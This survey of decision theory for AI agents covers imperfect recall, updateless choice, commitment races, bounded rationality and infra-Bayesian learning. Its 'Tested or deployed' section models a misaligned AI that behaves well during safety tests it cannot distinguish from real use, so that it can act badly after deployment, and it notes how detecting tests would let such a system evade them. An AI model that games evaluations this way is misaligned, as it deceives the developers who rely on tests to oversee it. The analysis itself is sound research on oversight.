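A game with several players may have no equilibrium when a player forgets an earlier choice. In one example, a footballer picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again when kicking. She can score only if her two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will guard it. If she picks at random both times, her choices will differ half the time, and she would do better to settle on a side. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. It would have one if a single coin toss settled both choices,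 but she would have to remember the result.

These results mean that a developer cannot count on gradual improvement to find the best plan for copies that share no memory. The plans that pass the CDT test are exactly those at which a method such as gradient descent can stop. In the game with two identical screens, such a method settles on B only if the copies start out choosing B more than a quarter of the time. If they start out choosing it less often than that, the method settles on A, although B is worth three times as much.

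In practice the outlook is better than this example suggests. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 61 problems. A popular commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28% of them. Gradual methods handled problems with millions of decision points. One family of these, regret matching, favours the options the agent most regrets not having taken, and was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. In the main set of examples, whenever the solver found the best plan, the gradual methods found an equally good one. But the researchers also constructed a game in which all the gradual methods end up arbitrarily far from the best plan.

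Two other approaches are to restrict the games or to give the player more memory. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies a class of games that can be solved in polynomial time, as long as the player always knows whether it has faced the current decision before. But *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that calculating how much the player would gain from better memory is itself intractable.

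### Tested or deployed

One family of those 61 problems is about safety tests. A developer runs an AI system in a simulated environment and deploys it only if it behaves well. The system can't tell the simulation from real use and doesn't remember earlier tests, so it faces the driver's problem, with tests in place of the first exit.

In the simplest example, a misaligned system gets 10 for acting badly once deployed, 1 for acting well, and 0 if a test catches it. Suppose the developer always runs n tests. If the system behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is gⁿ × (10 − 9g), and its best plan depends on n:

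| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance that it is deployed and acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 74% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 5% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |

So with nine tests, the system always behaves well, although its goals are as bad as before. The tests screen out some misaligned systems and give the rest a reason to behave well. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) prove more generally that a developer who can commit to a testing scheme can make both effects as strong as desired by adding tests.

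The system has this reason to behave well only while it can't recognise a test. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In their model, a system that faces several kinds of task may also behave well every time on one kind so that it can misbehave on another once deployed. A perfect record on the first kind is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on the second.

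### A simulation inside a predictor

A chooser in Newcomb's problem may not know whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Neal argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser, but a less accurate predictor could also do so. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe one that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin and, on heads, decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box.

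This has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, since the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails. A thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer gives 1/4. With a million dollars at stake, CDT recommends taking one box on either view. With a prize of $2,500 the views diverge:

- Thirder: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = +$167 for taking one box
- Halfer: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

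The thirder is the one who follows the best advance plan, because one-boxers average $1,875 here and two-boxers $1,625.

Cooper and colleagues show that if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of making each choice, some self-locating beliefs let CDT support the best advance plan. This holds even without a simulation, since one might argue that an agent should identify with anything that is sure to act as it does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. If the predictor's behaviour can change abruptly, for example if it fills the box only for agents at least 90% likely to take one box, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief works in every case.

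### What a simulated chooser has at stake

All these calculations assume that a simulated chooser wants the original to have the money. A simulation that wants money for itself gets none whatever it chooses. A selfish agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the simulation therefore gains $500 on average by taking both boxes, because it gains $1,000 if it is the original and nothing if it is the simulation.

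One could reply that an exact simulation has the same desires as the original, but "I want to be rich" refers to a different person in each. The reply works better for a program whose goal is to increase the balance of a particular bank account, since that goal is the same wherever the program runs. The argument also holds if the simulation cares a little about the original. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, it only has to value the original's money at more than a thousandth of its own, though smaller prizes would require more concern.

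The calculation about safety tests relies on the same assumption. A system that cared only about its present run would have no reason to pass a test for the sake of what it could do later. A system might also care about what happens in the test itself. Suppose again that 999 instances get a request in tests and one gets it in real use. Halfers and thirders agree that each instance has a 0.1% chance of being the real one, since all thousand exist. If nothing in a test matters to the system, that low probability doesn't affect its choice, because it scales the value of every option equally.

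But suppose the system also values good grades, and a certain answer would gain it 1 in each test and do harm it values at −500 in real use. Under CDT, that answer has an expected value of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499, so CDT recommends it. The best plan made in advance also includes it, with a total value of 999 − 500 = 499. A different theory of self-locating belief would not help, because the system is choosing well by its own values.

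## Should an agent keep to a plan after learning more?

Unlike the absent-minded driver, many agents learn something that counts against their plan while carrying it out. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man is stranded in the desert with no money on him. A passing motorist will take him to town if he promises to pay $100 when they arrive. The motorist reads faces well and leaves behind anyone who wouldn't pay. Once the man is in town, paying gains him nothing. It can't cause a rescue that has already happened and, since he knows he is safe, it isn't evidence of anything he cares about. Under both CDT and EDT, a selfish man should therefore keep his money. If he follows either theory, the motorist will see this in his face and leave him in the desert.

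The hitchhiker who pays has at least had his rescue. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described an agent that gets nothing for its money. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. The agent first hears about all this after the coin has landed tails. Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

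0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying simply loses $100. It won't meet Omega again, so it can't be buying a reputation.

A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar version. A lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left, at $100 each, and one of them must win. While you are out, a friend buys one for you, picks the losing ticket, and asks you for his $100 back. Several readers thought you should pay. Others replied that the friendship is worth something, and that the example didn't specify that the friend would have withheld the prize from someone unwilling to repay him.

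### Choosing from the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying in both original cases. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks what program an AI should run if its input contains all its memories and observations. The AI represents the world as a set of programs that may call its decision procedure, gives each a weight, and picks the output with the best expected result across all of them, including those its input rules out. In Nesov's case, the heads program contains a prediction of what the AI outputs on tails, so the AI still considers the heads program after seeing tails, and pays.

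An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy gives red a probability of 50% on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 (about 44%) on the second. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities, but the AI reaches them by working out which rule for turning past draws into predictions scores best on average.

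Wei Dai's original version chose an output for one input at a time. This causes trouble if two copies, numbered 1 and 2, must each pick A or B and earn money only if they pick differently. They have different inputs, and neither calculation settles which copy should pick A. Wei Dai's 2010 revision therefore chooses a whole policy. In the formula given by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a policy f has the value

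EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories of the world, E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the best f without looking at its input, and then does whatever f prescribes for that input.

The obvious objection to UDT is that it makes an agent pay for the sake of a world it knows isn't actual. One reply changes the case so that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other outcome. An agent that would pay on both outcomes ends up $9,900 richer either way. But EDT can also recommend paying, because paying on tails is evidence that the agent would have paid on heads. The example is therefore a better argument against CDT than against updating.

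In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) reached a similar theory by looking at what agents would bind themselves to do. In one of his cases, borrowed from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. A bettor who follows EDT always backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. She expects to lose $7 over the series, while a bettor who follows CDT ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

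The EDT bettor would have done as well if she could have bound herself beforehand to bet on the Yankees. Some philosophers conclude that her theory is not at fault and that she merely lacks a useful ability. Meacham rejects this excuse, because an agent that can bind itself faces a different decision. He describes a "committal" theory that tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. One might ask why anyone should act on her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. Meacham replies that this question assumes the standard theory's account of what is reasonable. His defence is fair, but it doesn't give people a reason to pay Omega if they don't already want to. Meacham also admits that his theory has odd results. For example, it tells an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of bars to go to one and plan not to drink, even if she expects that she will.

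*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers critics a way to accept the advice to pay without accepting the theory. It treats paying as cooperation with one's past self, which is a reason from outside decision theory.

### Time inconsistency

Economists studied the same difficulty long before Nesov. In 1955, Robert Strotz analysed people whose preferences between rewards on two dates change as the dates approach. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry, gives the example of someone to whom $100 in one week is worth as much as $200 in two weeks. Suppose she divides each sum by the number of weeks she must wait. She then prefers $200 in 53 weeks, which is worth 3.8, to $100 in 52 weeks, which is worth 1.9. But when the smaller sum is half a week away, it is worth 200 and the larger one only 133, so she abandons her plan to wait. This reversal can't happen if each extra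 week reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. Strotz suggested that people with changing preferences could either bind themselves to a plan or make only plans they will carry out.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a planner whose preferences never change can have a similar problem. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain, and announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the defences become worth paying for. People foresee this and build. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow fixed rules instead of choosing the best policy afresh each time.

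Work by the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen gave names to the possible responses. In the desert, they come out as follows:

- A **naive** chooser plans to pay, without noticing that he will change his mind in town.
- A **sophisticated** chooser foresees that he won't pay, and rules that plan out. He would gladly accept a device that forced him to pay.
- A **resolute** chooser plans to pay and then does so, because that was the plan.

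The driver rescues only the resolute chooser, unless the sophisticated one can find such a device.

Resolute choice can help even when an agent learns nothing unexpected. In a puzzle that Meacham discusses, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one at ever shorter intervals. She will lose 10 units of utility if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every one. If she could resolve to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple without the penalty.

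Writers on UDT often use "inconsistent" more broadly than philosophers do. *Updateless Decision Theory* calls CDT and EDT inconsistent because both refuse to pay Omega, though they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) points out that a sophisticated agent also refuses but is consistent, since it never planned to pay. The post's author replied that he calls a theory stable only if it always acts as its resolute version would. The commenter said this begs the question, and the definition does assume the conclusion. Nobody disputes that, before the toss, the sophisticated agent expects $4,950 less than one that would pay.

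Philosophers, computer scientists and economists all study plans that look best in advance but contain a step the agent will later want to skip. The reason for wanting to skip it varies. Strotz's saver has new preferences, Kydland and Prescott's government faces people who have already built their houses, and the agent that meets Omega has only learned how a coin landed. Economists mostly look for outside constraints, such as savings accounts that don't allow early withdrawals. McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to a plan it adopted earlier, whereas an updateless agent keeps to one it may never have considered.

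### Sequences of choices under EDT and CDT

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, worked out what the two standard theories recommend to an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent is part of an environment with a hidden state, such as an infection, that may influence both its acts and what it observes. To evaluate an act a after a history h, each theory needs a probability for the next observation e:

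- EDT by act: P(e | h, a)
- EDT by policy: P(e | h, a, π), where π is what the agent will do in every later situation
- CDT: P(e | h, do(a))

EDT has two versions because an agent can treat either its next act or its whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state. CDT has only one version because intervening on later acts provides no evidence about the hidden state and can't affect an earlier observation. Adding do(π) therefore leaves the probability unchanged.

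The main example is about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Suppose half of all people have it, and 80% of those with it would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of those without it. An agent is sure to meet a kitten later and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent uses EDT by policy, it reasons that it wouldn't pet the kitten, and this lowers its probability of having the parasite from 50% to 20%. It may then decide that the doctor isn't worth the fee. An agent that uses EDT by act doesn't take its choice about petting into account until it meets the kitten, so it still puts the probability at 50% and may pay.

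Everitt and colleagues also give two variants of Newcomb's problem. In one, before the forecast, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. In the other, it can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

| Problem | EDT by act | EDT by policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitten and doctor | see doctor, don't pet | skip doctor, don't pet | see doctor, pet |
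| Newcomb with contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, two boxes |

Both kinds of EDT agent refuse to look into the box because they would take both boxes once they knew what was inside. Everitt and colleagues have them plan backwards from the last step, which makes them sophisticated choosers. Even EDT by policy is not updateless, because it conditions on the history so far, and so it would refuse to pay Omega. An updateless agent could look into the box and still take only that box.

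Everitt and colleagues judge theories by how much utility their followers get, and conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer. They find that CDT's advice, unlike EDT's, can depend on which uncertainties the modeller assigns to the hidden state and which to chance, even if every observable probability stays the same. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues apply EDT to each act.

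### Which prior?

An updateless agent decides using probabilities from some earlier point, and choosing different ones can reverse its decisions. A reader of Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If the prior probability is p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega, refusing is worth $10,000 × p and paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), so the agent should pay only if p is below about 33%. An agent whose prior made the two equally likely would refuse Omega even after learning for certain that No-mega doesn't exist.

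Meacham considers three candidates for the right prior: the agent's actual first beliefs, the beliefs it ought to have without any evidence, and the beliefs of an ideal agent in its situation. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that the earlier the prior, the less the agent knows and the worse its mistakes become. An ordinary agent usually corrects a poor prior through experience, but an updateless one may follow a bad policy for ever. The post prefers an agent that uses EDT to choose a policy based on everything it knows now. This agent will pay Omega only if it anticipated such offers before the coin landed.

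*Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes an intermediate family of theories that allow some changes to the prior without full updating. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) divides the prior into hypotheses that bargain with one another. The agent picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if the agent updated. The result depends heavily on how one divides the prior. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying Omega is purely a loss for "tails", so the bargain can include paying only if "tails" gains from some other part of it. A single hypothesis that covers both outcomes would favour paying.

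Logical facts make the problem harder. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, and pays out if the digit is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may think even and odd equally likely. If it is updateless about logic, it will pay even after working out that the digit is odd. But the world in which it would have been rewarded is then logically impossible, so the agent needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has yet. It could also keep acting on a mathematical mistake forever, even after correcting it.

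One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* therefore proposes that agents update on their own calculations but not on their observations. Such agents would lose out in the π case, but would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The post's author doubts that the two kinds of information can be sharply separated, and worries that other agents might exploit those that treat the two differently.

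### Commitment races

Agents that can commit themselves may also compete to commit first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts have a reason to commit before they have thought enough. The outcome of the race depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment while it can still adapt, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time.

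Suppose a driver gets 1 for driving straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives straight, −10 for a crash, and 0 if both swerve. An uncommitted driver always swerves. If c is the chance that the other driver has already committed, committing is worth (1 − c) − 10c on average and staying flexible is worth −c, so committing is better whenever c is below 10%. Two drivers who each put that chance at 5% will both commit and crash.

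Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different standard of fair division. When they meet years later, they go to war. He thinks this could be more likely among AI systems than among people, because software can commit itself by changing its code. He compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. He isn't certain the problem is serious.

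Yudkowsky replied to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Martín Soto, who wrote the post, agrees but says the agent must still decide in advance which information its acts should depend on. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may clash. Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem, because an agent's opponents may become more intelligent too, just as improving at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of oneself.

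Commitments can also prevent conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes them as a natural way for AI agents to build trust, though the ability to make commitments also makes threats more credible. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. This would give people a reason to hand decisions over to AI agents and would make a mistaken commitment harder to undo.

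## How should an agent decide with limited computing power?

An agent may not have time to find the policy that looks best in advance. Leonard Savage saw this difficulty in his own decision theory. In a 1967 remark quoted in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991), he considers someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the bettor already knows, so the theory requires him to compute it, even if that costs more than he could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox.

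### From good enough to the best program

One answer is to look for a satisfactory act instead of the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed this in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). A chooser could sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then look for an act whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. For example, someone selling a house might accept any offer of at least $15,000. This makes sense if she has to answer each offer before she sees the next. Simon also tried the method on two chess positions. Sixteen moves allow about 10^24 legal lines of play, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines because he searched only for clearly won positions.

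This method, called satisficing, doesn't specify how high to set the standard. In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that finding the best way to deliberate also takes computation, often more than the original problem. A chess program would have to work out which lines of play are worth examining before it had examined them.

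Their alternative, bounded optimality, evaluates whole programs. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. A bounded-optimal program is

l* = arg max(l ∈ L) V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility that results from running program l on machine M in those environments.

A theory that evaluates acts can require an act that no program could find in time. If we evaluate programs instead, at least one must be best, because a given machine can run only finitely many. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and some program among them would score highest at chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. The score already accounts for computing time, since a program that takes too long loses on time. Nobody knows which chess program is best, but Russell and Subramanian could find the best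 program for simpler machines.

One of their examples is a mail sorter that must choose a bin for each letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose that a quick reading of the address takes 1 second and is worth 0.2 on average, and a careful reading takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5. If the next letter always arrives after exactly 5 seconds, the sorter should do only the careful reading. If it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the careful reading alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because half the time it finishes too late. Doing the quick reading first is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30, because the sorter has time for only the quick reading 50% of the time and for both readings 40% of the time. The best program therefore depends on when letters arrive as well as on the machine.

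The definition of bounded optimality needs a range of environments to be useful. If the only task is to name one particular digit of π, the best program prints that digit, and nobody can identify this program without computing the digit. Bounded optimality also leaves the hard decision to the designer, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, and the designer has limited computing power too.

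### Deciding how long to think

Lipman describes an agent that can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. The agent could test the number, but it may not know how long the test would take. It could buy a book about algorithms, but it may not know whether the book is worth reading. Each way of deciding is itself an option the agent has to evaluate, which starts an infinite regress.

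Lipman keeps adding these options, and the agent's uncertainty about them, until nothing new appears. He proves that this always happens, although it can take more steps than an ordinary infinite sequence contains. The agent then picks whichever option looks best to it. Economists can therefore model a limited reasoner consistently, but the model doesn't give the reasoner a procedure, and Lipman doesn't suppose that anyone thinks through the whole sequence. Philosophers still work on the regress, and *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) treats it as one of the paradoxes that a theory of bounded rationality has to resolve.

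Computer scientists usually end the regress by estimating the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines this as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for the computations. The agent should stop thinking when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth 15 with probability 0.3 and 5 otherwise. B's expected value is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8, so without further thought the agent should take A. If it first finds out what B is worth, it can take B when B is worth 15 and A when it isn't:

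0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5

Finding out therefore improves the expected payoff by 1.5. It is worthwhile at a cost of 1 but not at a cost of 2.

Choosing the best sequence of computations is intractable, so programs often consider only the immediate benefit of the next one. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that these short-sighted methods can beat programs that don't reason about their computations at all. But short-sighted methods can stop too early. Suppose evaluating option B takes two steps, each of which reduces utility by 0.6, and the first reveals nothing by itself. Together, the steps would add 1.5 in utility, for a net gain of 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, but a short-sighted program counts only the first step's loss of 0.6 and never starts.

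Information can also be valuable solely because it saves computation. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, imagine a secret number in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination reveals nothing about the secret, so the standard theory seems to assign them no value. But knowing them reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million, and many people would pay for that.

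### Games in which thinking is costly

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) models games in which each player chooses a program, and the payoffs depend on what the programs do and how complex they are. Complexity can mean running time, memory or code length. In the simplest example, one player is given a number and gets $2 for correctly determining whether it is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Under standard game theory, the player should always work out the answer. In this model, the player should pass if the computation lowers the payoff by more than $1.

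If computation reduces players' payoffs, a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and that a player's payoff is reduced by 1 for using a program that always makes the same throw and by 2 for using one that randomises. A player who randomises could gain at least 1 by always making the throw that does best against the opponent, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both always make the same throw, at least one of them could do better by switching to a throw that beats the other's. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising brings no extra reduction, the game is finite, and its probabilities and payoffs are computable.

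New equilibria can also arise when computation reduces players' payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, defecting in the last round gains 2. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, that gain is worth only about 0.01 in round 50. If the memory needed to count rounds reduces a player's payoff by more than that, two players using tit for tat are in equilibrium. One could test whether this explains why players cooperate by showing them how many rounds remain and seeing whether they cooperate less.

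*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) contrasts this approach, which goes back to Ariel Rubinstein, with Abraham Neyman's. Neyman limits how much computation a player can do instead of penalizing its use. He also found that players can cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though the strategies this requires are complicated.

Halpern and Pass admit that their framework can explain any behaviour if the alternatives carry a large enough penalty for complexity. They reply that people do stick with inferior strategies because switching takes effort. Their model also assumes that players know the penalty for using each program, and it leaves out the effort of choosing one, which is where Lipman's regress begins.

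### Probabilities for unproved statements

A person who has never computed the 87,653rd digit of π can reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 7. Probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

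*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30%, it will buy or sell that sentence's shares at 30 cents. Each day the reasoner sees some newly proved theorems and sets new prices.

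The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can exploit them. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time, and it exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Suppose a program will output either 0 or 1, and the reasoner prices both "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and later pays out $1. If the reasoner makes this mistake about a new program every day, the trader's profits grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices for such pairs must therefore eventually approach a total of $1, even before it can run the programs.

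By the same argument, its probability that the nth digit of π is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows, if no efficient method predicts the digits. A logical inductor also learns to predict its own beliefs, and its probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability in the limit. Unlike AIXI, it is computable. Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to combine all the traders into one and find prices at which the combined trader would gain nothing by trading. Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to prices, much as a smooth response to its own forecast guarantees that a self-predicting program has a correct one.

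The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use. Nearly all its guarantees concern the long run, so a logical inductor can have absurd beliefs about any particular question for a very long time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory doesn't estimate how much computation a task will take, or set an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to work on.

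### Testing promises

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that calculating expected utilities from a logical inductor's probabilities fails because the agent still needs to know what would follow from acts it won't take, and spurious counterfactuals arise when it tries to work that out. Their own theory avoids the question by never assigning a payoff to an untaken act.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. For each one it chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

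- **No overestimation:** in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in those tests must grow without limit.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, for example, one hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of $10. An agent that settled for $5 would have to test this hypothesis again and again, and would get $10 each time. It can therefore reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times, so its estimates rise to $10. Since it can't keep overestimating its rewards, it has to start taking the $10.

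Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's act and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances let them bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

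In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, a hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and promises $1,001,000 loses about $1,000,000 whenever it wins the auction. A hypothesis that recommends taking one box and promises $1,000,000 breaks even. The agent therefore learns to take one box, and its choices in such problems generally match those of evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would object that these tests compare rounds in which the boxes held different amounts.

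The theory also covers cases where perfect knowledge would lead to contradiction. Suppose one option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. No agent can know both payoffs and always pick the larger, because whichever option it picks, the other pays more. An agent that tests promises learns to take the 1/2. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about the current round. But many other outcomes are possible, and the theory doesn't determine which one they will reach.

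Like logical induction, this theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. It also assumes that the agent can recover from any losses its tests cause, which isn't true if a single bad act can destroy the agent.

### When every hypothesis is false

More time to think improves a logical inductor, but it doesn't help an agent whose hypotheses are all false. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a Bayesian agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% and that it is 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, it is normal for the numbers of heads and tails to differ by 100. The agent then favours one false hypothesis over the other by about 4 × 10^17 to 1.

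A vaguer hypothesis, that the chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%, would have been true. To act on it, the agent needs a way to choose without a single probability. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived such a rule from axioms about preferences. The agent has a set of probability functions C and gives each act a the value

V(a) = min(P ∈ C) Σ P(S) × U(a & S)

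The agent values each act at its lowest expected payoff, then picks the act with the highest value. Suppose one urn contains 50 red balls out of 100, and another contains between 30 and 70 red balls out of 100. A bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn is worth $50 with the first urn and $30 with the second. A bet against red has the same values. Many people prefer the first urn for both bets, which no single probability for the second urn can explain. The causal buyer who refused to buy either of the seller's boxes followed the same rule.

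The rule can make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether it is in world A or world B, and has no probabilities for them. It tosses a fair coin. On tails it gets 0 in world A and 10 in world B. On heads it must choose between two acts:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Act x | 6 | 0 |
| Act y | 3 | 3 |

Before the toss, a plan to choose x is worth 3 in world A and 5 in world B, and a plan to choose y is worth 1.5 and 6.5. The plan to choose x is better in the worst case, with 3 against 1.5. But if the coin lands heads and the agent ignores tails, the worst case is 0 for x and 3 for y, so the agent switches to y.

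Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends worst-case choice to agents that learn. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps the value it would have received in them by adding it to each hypothesis as a fixed sum. In the example, world B keeps the 5 it contributed through tails, so the worst case is still 3 for x and 1.5 for y, and the agent keeps to its plan. This resembles updateless choice, which also counts outcomes in branches the agent knows are not actual.

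### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested the agents on very small problems, mostly "bandits", in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two arms and gets a reward with some probability. With only one probability function, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as it should.

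In the next test, the agents knew only that the first arm's chance of a reward was between 30% and 70%, that the second's was between 40% and 80%, and that both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a reward. It would keep doing so even if the first arm had given more rewards for a long time, because an adversary could lower that arm's chance to 30% once the agent switched. The Bayesian agents' choices depended on their priors, and some chose the first arm, but a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

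Their version of Newcomb's problem had $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the opaque box when the predictor was right more than 55% of the time and both boxes when it was less accurate, as EDT recommends. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and a model in which the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that the program works, but a causal decision theorist would dispute the model.

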